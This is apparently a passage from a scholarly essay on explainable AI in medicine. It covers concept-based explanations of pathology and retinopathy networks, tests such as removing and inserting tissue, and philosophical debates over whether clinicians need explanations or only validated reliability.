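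The edited picture may also look unlike the images the network was trained on, and the network may respond to that difference instead of the concept. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures with grey hair were of poorer quality and that this may have contributed to the changed decisions.

### Removing and inserting tissue

In pathology, researchers can avoid generated images. A digital slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the software cuts it into thousands of patches. One network describes each patch with a list of numbers. A second network gives every patch an attention weight, adds up the weighted descriptions and classifies the total. Since the order of the patches makes no difference, researchers can remove patches or add some from another slide, and the network can still process the result.

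Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues use this in a method called HIPPO, described in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024). They tested classifiers that detect breast cancer in lymph nodes, built on six pathology models. The test slides came from 49 patient samples with cancer and 80 without, and pathologists had outlined all the tumours.

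A classifier built on a model called UNI made no mistakes on the original slides, 49 of which showed cancer. Researchers then removed every patch that touched a tumour, so the correct answer for all 49 became "no cancer", but the classifier still reported cancer in 27% of them. The figure fell to 12% when they removed another millimetre of tissue around each tumour. Inserting tissue from this margin into normal slides was enough to produce a positive result for an average of 10 of the 49 cancers. The classifier had therefore learned to use tissue near a tumour as well as the tumour itself, which was not apparent from its perfect accuracy on the original slides.

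The researchers also inserted tumour into the 80 normal slides. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy on real slides with the share of these artificial slides in which they detected cancer.

| Underlying model | Balanced accuracy on real slides | Detected after inserting a whole small metastasis | Detected after inserting one tumour patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 100% | 96% | 59% |
| Virchow2 | 96% | 85% | 70% |
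| Phikon | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| REMEDIS | 95% | 75% | 100% |
| CTransPath | 89% | 93% | 65% |
| RetCCL | 77% | 40% | 100% |

UNI's alarming result in the last column depends on a single patch, 0.128 millimetres wide. RetCCL's classifier detected that patch every time but missed most of the small metastases, so the column is weak evidence of sensitivity to small tumours in general. Stronger evidence comes from a search for the tumour patches that affected each classifier least. In some cases, the researchers added up to 1.5 square millimetres of tumour without getting a positive result.

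Heatmaps of slides are often based on attention weights, and HIPPO shows how these can mislead. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a blue square, imitating a pathologist's pen mark, to every cancer-free slide and trained a new classifier, which reached perfect accuracy. Its attention map highlighted the tumours, but removing them did not change its predictions, because it had learned to classify a slide as cancerous whenever the blue square was missing.

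The attention weights on a slide add up to 1, so some patches must receive high weights even if nothing in them affects the result. Suppose the score is a weighted sum, and a slide has two patches with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If their descriptions are worth 0 and 5 points, they contribute 0 and 1 to the score. The heatmap would highlight the patch that contributes nothing. *CAR-MIL* (2026) tries to make attention more reliable during training by adding a branch that has to reach a different prediction by redistributing the weights only slightly.

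A heatmap can still suggest what to test. One classifier missed the cancer in a slide and gave most of its attention to fat. Removing the fat corrected the classification. Inserting the same fat into the 48 other cancer slides caused five of the tested classifiers to miss one to five cancers each.

HIPPO tests regions, however, and a region can contain more than the concept in question. Removing a patch at the edge of a tumour also removes the other tissue in it. Patches from another patient carry that patient's staining, so a classifier may react to the difference in colour. Although the method leaves no grey boxes or smudges, it can still create images unlike the slides a laboratory produces, such as a slide made up entirely of tumour or a healthy lymph node with a square of another patient's cancer.

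### Scoring explanations by their predictions

Someone who understands what a network does should be able to predict its output for new images. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) define an explanation as a description in ordinary language that makes such predictions possible. They write that a good explanation must be open to criticism and hard to change without spoiling its predictions, and that its credibility must not depend on who proposed it.

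Schirris and colleagues examined a network that estimates risk from slides of bowel cancer. Earlier analyses suggested that it gives high scores to aggressive tumour and to tumour growing into fat, and low scores to well-organised tissue and immune cells. To test this, they moved a small window across a slide so that a new kind of tissue gradually entered it, and tracked the score. As fat among tumour cells came into view, the score rose from 6 to 11, as predicted. Healthy glands should have lowered the score but often raised it. Immune cells raised it in one place but coincided with low scores in many others. In slides for a talk, the researchers added healthy glands to the explanation as a tentative fourth feature.

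A moving window uses only real tissue, but as new tissue enters on one side, other tissue leaves on the opposite side. The score may have risen when the glands appeared because tissue that had kept it low was leaving at the same time. Repeating the test in many places, with different tissue leaving the window, would reduce this problem.

Schirris and colleagues compared whole explanations using GPT-4o, a general model that handles images and text. GPT-4o described each of 132 patches, then used the description and one explanation to predict whether the network's score was high or low. Two of the explanations were meant to fail. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions, where 0.5 is chance.

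| Explanation | All 132 patches | 29 patches with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it, tumour lowers it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour raises it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation from earlier analyses | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The method clearly separates a sensible explanation from its opposite, but not the detailed explanation from the crude one. The detailed one scored well even though the moving window had contradicted parts of it. Schirris and colleagues think sorting patches only into high and low may be too coarse to reveal the difference. GPT-4o's mistakes in reading tissue also lower the scores, so a poor score does not necessarily count against the explanation.

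An explanation can predict a network's output well without identifying what the network uses. If the network responded to dark nuclei, and tumours usually had dark nuclei, "tumour raises the score" would predict its output well. Prediction scores are therefore most useful for rejecting explanations. Explanations that predict well still need further testing, which in this example means changing the tumour and the nuclei separately.

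### Testing in more than one hospital

A link can pass all these tests in one hospital and fail in the next. Boge and Mosig describe a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise images from an emergency room's machine, because pneumonia was more common among the patients there. If researchers had named the responsible variable "pneumonia" and checked it against laboratory tests of the same patients, the tests would have confirmed pneumonia more often where the variable was high. Lowering the variable would also have lowered the network's score. Yet the variable would have been useless for detecting pneumonia in a hospital with only one X-ray machine.

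Schuhmacher and colleagues took their samples from a registry with 188 centres, which protects against some local peculiarities. But a single institute processed the tissue, and all the infrared images came from microscopes of the same type. In a separate experiment, they trained a version of the network on ordinary stained images from other collections and applied it to three slides from the registry. The network missed part of the tumour in one slide, possibly because the training images contained no similar structures.

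A model can perform worse on data from another collection for several reasons. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* examines a classifier for microsatellite instability, a genetic defect that helps to predict whether immune therapy will work. The classifier's AUROC was 0.73 in the original collection and 0.67 in 105 patients from another one. The second collection contained frozen tissue instead of formalin-preserved tissue, and the 0.06 drop is smaller than the variation between training rounds (0.08). To find out whether a concept link no longer held, researchers would have to repeat the test of the link itself in the second collection, with tissue prepared in both ways.

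## Whether a concept link explains a diagnosis

Suppose that a concept link has passed its tests. The variable agrees with stained tissue or with specialists' marks, removing the finding from an image changes the output, and researchers have ruled out the other meanings they could think of. The argument for treating such a link as an explanation of the diagnosis is short:

1. The network's output depends on the variable z.
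2. z stands for the medical concept C.
3. Medical knowledge connects C with the disease D.
4. Therefore, citing C explains the diagnosis.

For retinopathy, the explanation would be that the network graded an eye as diseased because the eye has microaneurysms, which are a sign of diabetic damage. Tests of the link support the first two parts of this explanation, and medical textbooks support the third. Whether the link explains the diagnosis depends on whether "the diagnosis" means the output for one patient, the network's general way of diagnosing patients, or the disease itself.

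### One output, the whole network and the disease

Imagine a network that refers a patient to a specialist if its score is above 3, where

score = 2m + 4u

The variable m is 1 if the eye has microaneurysms and 0 otherwise, and u is an unnamed variable between 0 and 1. Anna has microaneurysms and a u of 0.5, so her score is 4. Without the microaneurysms it would be 2, and the network would not refer her. Ben also has microaneurysms, but his u is 1, so his score is 6. Without the microaneurysms it would be 4, and the network would still refer him.

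Both scores depend on m, so the first three statements are true of both patients. But microaneurysms explain only Anna's referral, since the network would have referred Ben anyway. The same link can therefore explain one patient's output but not another's.

A concept C can explain a network's output even if C has no medical connection to the disease. For example, surgical ink made some models more likely to call a skin lesion malignant. Citing the ink would explain such an output, although ink has nothing to do with the biology of cancer. The medical connection matters because it affects whether the output is based on good evidence, and therefore whether the network's answer is likely to be right in other hospitals.

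Explaining a disease requires identifying its causes. A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm but does not explain it, and microaneurysms similarly result from the damage that diabetes does to small blood vessels. An explanation of why Anna developed retinopathy has to include her diabetes and what high blood sugar does to capillaries. Other concepts refer to causes. Anti-inflammatory painkillers, a concept researchers tested in the kidney injury network, can damage the kidneys. But doctors already knew this from pharmacology, and the network's use of the concept adds nothing to their account of how the damage occurs.

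### Adding a second label

Writing about AI in medicine, Durán (2021) argues in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* that people have long interpreted classifications as explanations and should distinguish the two. In his analysis, a scientific explanation needs something to be explained, something that explains it, and an explanatory relation between them.

A bottleneck model that reports "bone spur: 0.9" and then "arthritis: grade 2" has classified the X-ray twice, but the labels alone do not show how the two findings are related. A radiologist who asked why the knee was arthritic would learn only that the software had also detected a spur.

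A tested concept link supplies the missing relation, at least for the software. It shows what grade the model would have given if the bone spur score had been zero, which no label does. However, this relation is between two quantities in a program, as Koh and colleagues stressed about corrections to their knee model. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the link as an explanation of the model's output, but it still applies to using the link to explain the disease.

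### Whether an explanation has to be true

In philosophy, the factivity condition is the requirement that everything in an explanation be true. Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that accounts of neural networks cannot meet it. He mainly criticizes a 2021 proposal by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who apply several standard theories of explanation to networks. One is Carl Hempel's, in which scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. For a network, the weights would replace the laws, and the pixels would be the particular facts. Erasmus and his co-authors argue that such a deduction remains an explanation however long it gets.

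Páez has three objections:

- Even with all the weights, nobody can make sense of how they relate to the features of the input.
- Many different sets of weights would predict equally well, so nobody can verify which set produced the output.
- Laws are general, whereas a list of weights describes one custom-made program.

The objection about verification confuses whether the training data determine a unique set of weights with whether anyone can know which weights are in use. The data may not determine a unique set, but the program that a clinic runs contains one particular set, and anyone who has the file can read it. A complete and true account of an output is therefore available, but it is useless to a human reader, which is Páez's point about making sense of the weights. The objection about laws is convincing against Hempel's theory, but it does not apply to theories that explain an event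 by what would have happened under different conditions. Páez says that a theory of this kind would suit networks better, though he thinks it also has problems.

Simpler accounts of a network are readable, but Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that they "must be wrong", because if a simple model matched the network perfectly, people could use it instead. Rudin's argument concerns surrogate models, which imitate a whole network with something simpler, such as a decision tree.

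A concept link can be true without reproducing everything the network does. The statement that Anna's score would have been 2 without microaneurysms is exactly true, although it leaves out what u is and how the network computes it. People say something false when they turn the link into a broader claim, such as "the network refers patients who have microaneurysms". They are then ignoring u and treating the variable as if it never missed a microaneurysm or responded to dust.

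Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends simplifications of this kind. Critics say that a simple model of a network computes something different from the network and sometimes gives different answers, so it offers a rationalization and not real understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that they rule out understanding, because scientists regularly learn from idealizations, descriptions that they know to be false in some respects. An example is the ideal gas law,

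PV = nRT

which relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. The law treats molecules as if they did not attract each other and took up no space. The van der Waals equation corrects for both:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

where a and b are constants for each gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 0 °C, the simple law gives a pressure about 0.5% higher than the corrected one if the gas fills 22.4 litres. In one litre, the difference is about 13%. People who know this can safely use the simple law for thin gases, and it teaches them something true about how pressure depends on volume.

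Fleisher lists three benefits that help to distinguish an idealization from a plain mistake. An idealization makes a model simple enough to grasp. It can flag factors that make no difference by setting them to an obviously false value, such as zero. It can also direct attention to one causal pattern by leaving out others that do make a difference. For instance, biologists who study why vampire bats share food use models with infinitely many bats that reproduce asexually. Fleisher applies these ideas to LIME, not to concept links. LIME approximates a network's behaviour around one input with a weighted sum.

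Anna's case shows why the difference between flagging and focusing matters for concept links. "The network referred Anna because of her microaneurysms" leaves out u, which is legitimate as a way of focusing on one cause. But a clinician might wrongly take the omission to mean that u made no difference, when Anna's score would have been only 2 if u had been 0. The sentence needs an addition, such as "and because of something else that nobody has identified".

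Fleisher concedes that current methods often disagree about which features were important and that some are easy to manipulate, so the defence shows only that success is possible in principle. An idealization also needs known limits. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) proposes a framework for separating successful idealizations from deceptive explanations, based on how closely a model matches the original, how people handle its limitations and where they use it. For a concept link, this would mean reporting the cameras and patients for which it holds and how often the variable is wrong. These limits are easier to find for networks than for bats, because researchers can run a network on as many images as they like and see where the simple description fails.

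Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, uses "bounded factivity" to mean truth within limits that the researchers state openly. Oh acknowledges that the idea still lacks measurable criteria for how narrow the limits should be. Without such criteria, researchers could excuse almost any failure by declaring it out of bounds afterwards, so they would have to state the limits before testing.

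Páez's view is closer to this position than his objections suggest. He recommends giving up the word "explanation" for AI methods and aiming for understanding, which does not require complete truth. He measures understanding by what people can do with their knowledge, such as saying what would have happened in other circumstances or repairing a system. By that standard, an ophthalmologist who can use the link to predict which patients the network will refer understands something about the network, whether or not the link counts as an explanation.

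### Explaining parts and explaining the whole

A set of true statements about separate parts of a network can still give a wrong idea of how it works. Suppose that a network computes

score = 2m + 2h − 3mh

where m and h are 1 if an eye has microaneurysms and haemorrhages respectively. Researchers test microaneurysms in eyes without haemorrhages and find that they raise the score by 2. They test haemorrhages in eyes without microaneurysms and get the same result. Both links are correct, but anyone who expected an eye with both findings to score 4 would be wrong, because it scores 1.

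In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) raise this kind of objection to most current research on explaining AI. They call its approach "divide and conquer", because researchers apply one method at a time to answer one question for one group of users. This can show which features influenced an output, but not how the network works as a whole or how it will behave in new situations. They also deny that averaging over many inputs solves the problem. A graph of a feature's average effect, like a TCAV score, describes the network's overall behaviour but not the organisation that produces it.

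Their example of an unexpected failure comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP could classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. Highlighting the label as important would not explain the mistake, because it would not show why the model relied on the writing instead of the object. Researchers who studied the inside of the model found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

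The example supports concept links more than Kästner and Crook acknowledge. A careful concept link, showing that a unit responds to a concept in both pictures and writing, explained the failure without an account of the rest of the model. It could do so because researchers tested the unit with more than one kind of input.

Their main case, which goes further, is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves, a task that involves about 50,000 weights in five early layers. The researchers generated images to find what individual units responded to, sorted the units into families and traced the connections back to the input. Simple edge detectors fed into units for short lines, which fed into units for curves. To check whether the units responded only to particular curved objects, the researchers tested them with artificial curves in different colours,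 filled and unfilled. Finally, they set the weights of a new circuit by hand according to their explanation, and it responded to images much as the original did.

Rebuilding InceptionV1's curve-detection circuit was a demanding test, because a wrong account of how the units worked together would probably have produced a circuit that behaved differently. But curve detection is only one of the network's many functions, so explaining it falls well short of explaining the whole network. The equivalent test for a retinopathy network would be to build a microaneurysm detector by hand and connect it to a hand-built grading rule.

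Kästner and Crook respond to several doubts about extending such work. They argue that researchers need not examine billions of weights one by one, because the same patterns recur within a network and findings about one network may transfer to others. If people lack concepts for what they find, they can invent them, as biologists have often done. Kästner and Crook offer these replies as reasons to try. They also accept that a single method can be enough to explain a particular output, and that a full investigation may be worth the effort only where mistakes are serious. Their objection therefore applies to using a few concept links to explain a network's general behaviour, but not to using one to explain Anna's referral.

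### Heatmaps that matched a known mechanism

Boge and Mosig ask when such methods can explain something about the disease. One of their cases concerns tumours with microsatellite instability, the genetic defect that helps to predict whether immune therapy will work. Microsatellites are short stretches of DNA in which the same few letters repeat. Scientists understand the instability fairly well:

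1. Genes that normally repair copying errors in DNA are defective.
2. Errors accumulate, including in the parts of several genes that code for proteins.
3. Some of the altered genes produce proteins that the immune system treats as foreign.
4. Immune cells enter the tumour in a distinctive pattern.

Some of the effects are visible under a microscope, and networks can recognise unstable tumours from tissue slides accurately enough for clinical use. In 2023, Wagner and colleagues produced eight heatmaps from one such network. The highlighted areas matched the patterns pathologists would expect from the mechanism. For example, one heatmap showed that the network used areas rich in mucus, which have a causal link to the instability.

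This result looks ideal for the adequacy argument because the network's output depends on a feature that pathologists can name and that an established causal mechanism connects with the disease. Boge and Mosig agree that the resulting explanation is about processes in the body and not just about software. But they argue that it comes almost entirely from prior knowledge. A pathologist who had never heard of the network could give the same account of why unstable tumours contain mucus and immune cells, so the network adds nothing to what the explanation says about the disease.

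The match did not test the mechanism either. Scientists had used the mechanism to interpret the heatmaps, so the heatmaps were not independent evidence for it. Philosophers call evidence "use-novel" if nobody used it to construct the hypothesis it is supposed to support, and Boge and Mosig find no use-novel predictions in this case. The heatmaps do give some information about the network, because they could have highlighted pen marks or empty glass. But heatmaps based on attention can mislead, so researchers would still need to remove the mucus and see whether the output changed.

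According to Boge and Mosig, a new test would have been possible only if a heatmap had pointed to a factor that the accepted mechanism did not include. If one of the eight had highlighted nerve fibres at the edge of the tumour, for example, researchers could have proposed that defective DNA repair changes how nerves grow there. They could then have used a genetic test to sort new patients' tumours into stable and unstable, stained the nerves, and compared the two groups. They could also have disabled a repair gene in laboratory-grown tissue and watched the nerves. The accepted mechanism gives no reason to expect a difference in either experiment, so finding one would have supported the new hypothesis and finding none would have counted against it.

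Requiring a new factor may be slightly too strict. If a heatmap had shown that mucus, a familiar factor, mattered only at the tumour's edge, its position could have suggested an equally testable hypothesis.

Boge and Mosig contrast the tumours with a case from drug research. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to distinguish compounds that act on two biological targets from those that act on only one. They measured how much each part of a molecule contributed to the predictions. For several compounds with two targets, the important parts together formed the structure of caffeine. A few compounds with one target also contained caffeine, and the models misclassified almost all of them, as one would expect if the models relied on caffeine.

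The researchers could now propose a hypothesis about chemistry, that the caffeine structure causes certain compounds to act on two targets. In the literature, they found a 2008 study in which caffeine derivatives, different from the compounds they had analysed, acted on two particular targets. The study was older than the hypothesis but still use-novel, because nobody had used it to construct the hypothesis. The 2009 report of hobnail cells in lung cancers with EGFR mutations could be a similar check on the feature that pathologists later found with an autoencoder.

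Boge and Mosig regard caffeine as the only reasonable explanation left. But it probably matters only for some combinations, because in an earlier experiment, models trained on one pair of targets typically did no better than guessing on another pair. Boge and Mosig suggest comparing large, varied groups of compounds with and without caffeine to test the causal claim further.

A study of diabetes comes closer to what a concept link might achieve in medicine. Oh describes how Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes from stained sections of the pancreas. The usual account of the disease centres on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied instead on two other types of cell and on nerve tissue. Prompted by the heatmaps, the researchers also measured the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells.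 The fat cells were significantly closer in people with diabetes, after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index. This goes beyond the accepted account, so it gave researchers something new to test. But the measurement does not show whether nearby fat damages the islets or whether the disease changes where fat accumulates.

### Evidence about the world and knowledge of the network

If prior knowledge did nearly all the explaining in the tumour case, opening up the network might seem unnecessary. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, defends a general claim along these lines. What mainly limits how much people can understand about the world from a network, she argues, is "link uncertainty" and not opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting a model with the phenomenon it is about. As in link opacity, the link is between a whole model and the world. (Fleisher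 uses Sullivan's term for not knowing which features of the world a model's components track, which is closer to a missing concept link.)

Sullivan starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to a free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. People can see from this that mild preferences could produce segregation, even if they don't know how a programmer implemented the model. Sullivan calls this a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation of why real cities are segregated also requires evidence that residents move for such reasons.

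She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

| Network | Evidence connecting it with the world | What people can understand from it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises melanoma in photographs | Extensive, because doctors know a great deal about how malignant moles look | Why a particular mole needs attention |
| Deep Patient, which predicts 78 conditions from medical records | Mixed; it did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it routinely | That records make such predictions possible, and which correlations deserve study |
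| Predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Very poor; many of the features were matters of grooming and style | Nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

Sullivan concludes that evidence accounts for the difference in understanding, since the opacity is the same. The comparison shows that evidence matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity never varies. Testing that would require two networks with equally good evidence, only one of which people could interpret. Suppose two skin networks are equally accurate and both rely on an arrangement of blood vessels that no dermatologist has described. If researchers can identify the arrangement in one network, they can look for it in tissue and study its cause, whereas the other network gives them only a diagnosis.

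Sullivan's position partly allows for this. She excludes networks about which people know only the inputs and outputs, and she relies on methods such as saliency maps to check that a network isn't using a stand-in, like snow in photographs of wolves. Gathering evidence about what a network has found therefore requires knowing at least roughly what it has found.

According to Boge and Mosig, Räz and Beisbart reply that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding. Scientists have learned a great deal about which protein shapes exist from AlphaFold2, a network that predicts them, but they have not learned from it why a protein folds into its shape. Räz and Beisbart think researchers can gain that stronger, explanatory kind of understanding only if they know which features a network uses and how it combines them, and so how it behaves in general.

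Boge and Mosig agree about the features but not about the need to understand the model in general. In the particle physics experiment described earlier, removing information about mass from the data showed what the network had relied on but revealed nothing about its inner workings. If they are right, a concept link could help to explain a disease even if nobody could give the kind of account Kästner and Crook want. The link would identify something in the patient worth testing, and the explanation would come from the tests.

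### What a tested link can explain

The adequacy argument holds for some of the network's outputs. It needs considerable further support to cover the network's general behaviour, and it fails for the disease unless researchers add evidence from outside the network.

| Thing to explain | What a concept link can contribute | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One output | An explanation, though often a partial one | The variable is right about this patient, and the output would have been different without the finding |
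| The network's general behaviour | One part of an explanation | The link holds for the relevant patients and equipment, and researchers know how the variable combines with others |
| The disease | A hypothesis | The hypothesis goes beyond what medicine already accepts, and new evidence from patients or tissue supports it |

The variable must be right about the individual patient. This condition is easy to overlook because researchers usually establish a link from many patients at once. If a speck of dust had raised Anna's microaneurysm variable, it would be false to say that the network referred her because she had microaneurysms, even if the variable is right 95% of the time. The correct explanation would be that dust had raised a variable that normally tracks microaneurysms. Someone has to look at Anna's eye to tell which explanation is true.

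## Whether clinicians need explanations, and whether concept explanations help them

If someone has to look at Anna's eye to find out whether an explanation is true, her ophthalmologist might wonder why she needs the explanation at all. She could rely on the network's record with thousands of earlier patients instead. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two views about whether such a record is enough:

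- Validation View: if an opaque device has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices, a clinician is justified in using its output.
- Explanation View: a clinician is justified in using an opaque device's output only if she is offered an explanation that enables her to understand why the device produced it.

The two views conflict over a device that has passed its tests but offers no explanations. Both could be wrong, because clinicians might need explanations for some decisions but not others.

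### Why testing might be enough

The main argument for the Validation View compares networks with drugs. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, traces it to the philosopher Alex John London, who published it in 2019. In outline:

1. Doctors are justified in prescribing a drug that trials have shown to work, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. Researchers can test a diagnostic network as strictly as a drug.
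3. Not knowing how a network works is no worse than not knowing how a drug works.
4. Therefore, doctors are justified in using a network that has passed such tests, even if nobody can explain its outputs.

Doctors have often used treatments long before anyone could explain them. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of citrus fruit, which probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy when nobody knew why it worked. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, because they thought that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that patients survived just as long after smaller operations.

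Strict trials of networks are possible but rare. Lunde found evaluations on patient outcomes for only three AI devices on the US market. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) points out that most AI devices on that market had entered it through a procedure that requires equivalence to an existing product but usually doesn't require a clinical trial. Taken strictly, the Validation View therefore justifies using very few current products.

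The most disputed part of the argument is the comparison between not knowing how a drug works and not knowing how an algorithm works. Pierce and colleagues cite a reply by Véliz and others that aspirin always works the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. A network with fixed weights doesn't change, but its inputs can. Grote describes a retinopathy network that outperformed specialists during development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many photographs ungradable. He argues that a drug's effects often carry over from a trial to ordinary patients, while a network may fail at another hospital in the same city.

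A defender of validation can answer that hospitals should then test the network locally and repeat the test whenever they change their equipment. This would catch many failures, but each test needs enough local patients with a confirmed diagnosis, and average performance can hide a failure that affects only a few of them. Knowing which changes are dangerous also helps. For example, a clinic that knew its network relied on surgical ink would know to test it on unmarked skin.

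### Reliability as a reason for belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a good record justifies belief. They call it computational reliabilism, and they take it from the work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations. Doctors are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. More formally,

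P(next results trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy, given that earlier results came from an unreliable process by luck)

Their example is a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Hospital staff who cannot follow the calculation may still believe that a dose is right if they have evidence of the system's reliability. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence:

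- verification and validation, which compare results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on peculiarities of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgment of experts

They put particular weight on experts, partly because reliability varies between institutions. For instance, IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

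Grote objects that the formal definition is too weak. If luck would give the right answer half the time, a system that was right 55% of the time would satisfy the inequality, but it would not be reliable enough to set a dose of chemotherapy. The four kinds of evidence also have no thresholds, so a hospital could not use the list to decide whether to buy a product. Grote considers the theory a promising research programme that still needs these details.

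Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods only move the problem from the network to a second algorithm. If that algorithm produces a heatmap or a decision tree to show how the network works, a doctor still needs a reason to believe that the explanation is accurate, and the second algorithm may be just as opaque as the network.

Durán and Jongsma's own theory suggests that if a record of successful tests can justify belief in an opaque diagnosis, it can also justify belief in the output of an opaque explanation method. Researchers build such a record for the link between an internal variable and a concept when they compare the variable with stained tissue or with lesions that specialists have marked. Durán and Jongsma also propose adding transparency to the list of evidence for reliability. They call it necessary at one point, although they say elsewhere that reliabilism does not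 require it.

### Explanations that mislead

Babic and colleagues think regulators should require good clinical trials of higher-risk devices instead of explanations. Like Rudin, they criticise surrogate models, which are simple imitations of a network. They argue that users gain only "ersatz understanding" because a surrogate's reasons may not be the network's. Changing a few pixels can produce a completely different explanation. An inaccurate explanation could also mislead investigators after a medical error.

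They contrast such explanations with interpretable models, in which the explanation uses the same function as the prediction. For some decisions, such as who gets scarce dialysis machines, they would insist on an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules in advance.

Concept methods share features with both sides of this division. The second half of a bottleneck model is interpretable if it is a simple weighted sum of concept scores, but the half that produces the scores is not. TCAV explains a network after training, yet it uses the network's own gradients instead of fitting a surrogate. The objection about false reasons therefore applies less directly to concept methods than to surrogate models. In Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin*, a 2021 collection of experts' reactions, the ethicist Peter Dabrock accuses Babic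 and colleagues of inventing a straw man, arguing that researchers do not separate the two approaches so sharply.

Another warning is that clinicians may misread explanations. Holm discusses a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who use the term "interpretability gap" because heatmaps leave clinicians to guess what mattered in the bright areas. Clinicians will probably assume it was the features they would consider important themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend thorough validation in many different populations. Holm replies that developers could add text naming the relevant features. Holm also argues, like Fleisher, that an explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful.

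Concept explanations name the feature that a heatmap only locates, but a wrong name can mislead more than no name. If a score labelled "blue-whitish veil" responds to surgical ink, a dermatologist who sees a bluish area may accept the label without considering the ink. A heatmap of the same area would have left the dermatologist to work out what the model was responding to.

These dangers are greatest when a busy doctor sees the explanation next to a diagnosis. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use approximate explanations to generate hypotheses and improve a system. In the Science Media Center's collection, Thomas Neumuth of Leipzig University suggests that regulators could require manufacturers to examine opaque models with methods such as concept activation vectors and analyse the risks they find. Concept links would then be part of validation, and clinicians might never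 see them.

### Whether a doctor can know that an opaque system is right

Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time, because she was right by luck. Many of them hold that a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it when forming her belief the way she did. This is called the safety condition.

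Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, apply this idea to a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, and his belief about the patient is true. They argue that he still lacks knowledge, for a combination of reasons: the system is opaque, AI systems can malfunction, he can't check whether this output is correct, and the stakes are high. Their version of the condition, Safety*, considers how easily the belief could be false relative to the doctor's perspective, and he couldn't tell a malfunction from a correct output.

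A reliabilist could reply that only the system's actual rate of malfunction matters. If it almost never malfunctions, the doctor could not easily have been wrong, however things look to him. The argument therefore depends on tying safety to his perspective. That may rule out too much, because doctors also act on blood counts from laboratories they have never visited, where a mistake can be just as serious. One difference is that a doctor who doubts a blood count can send a second sample to another laboratory, whereas running the same network again on the same data will normally repeat the error.

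A concept explanation would give the doctor something to check. If the system reported a large tumour and the pathologist had measured a small one, the doctor would know something had gone wrong. The explanation would help less if the system had recognised every finding correctly but combined them into the wrong risk estimate. The doctor might be justified in acting on the prediction even without knowing, in the philosophers' sense, that it is correct, because treatment decisions usually rest on probabilities.

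### Reasons for patients and for doctors

Holm's main argument for explanations concerns patients. Evidence-based medicine requires doctors to combine the best research evidence with their own expertise and the patient's values, and in many cases to reach the decision together with the patient. In an example Holm borrows from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and the system's accuracy, but not why this operation is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm doubts that she can make an informed choice from this information.

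He accepts that validated accuracy may be enough for other decisions, so his conclusion is weaker than the Explanation View as he defines it, which requires an explanation every time.

Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors have to explain the treatments, not the algorithm. A system could list several suitable treatments with their risks, and the patient could choose according to her values. They also stress that doctors who trust a result must still decide what to do about it. If a reliable algorithm detected a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Both groups would be putting safety first, and explaining the algorithm would not resolve their disagreement.

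This is persuasive about conflicts of values, but the woman with breast cancer may have a factual question, such as whether the system assumed she had an inherited mutation that a test has since ruled out. An accurate concept explanation could answer that, but a list of treatments would not.

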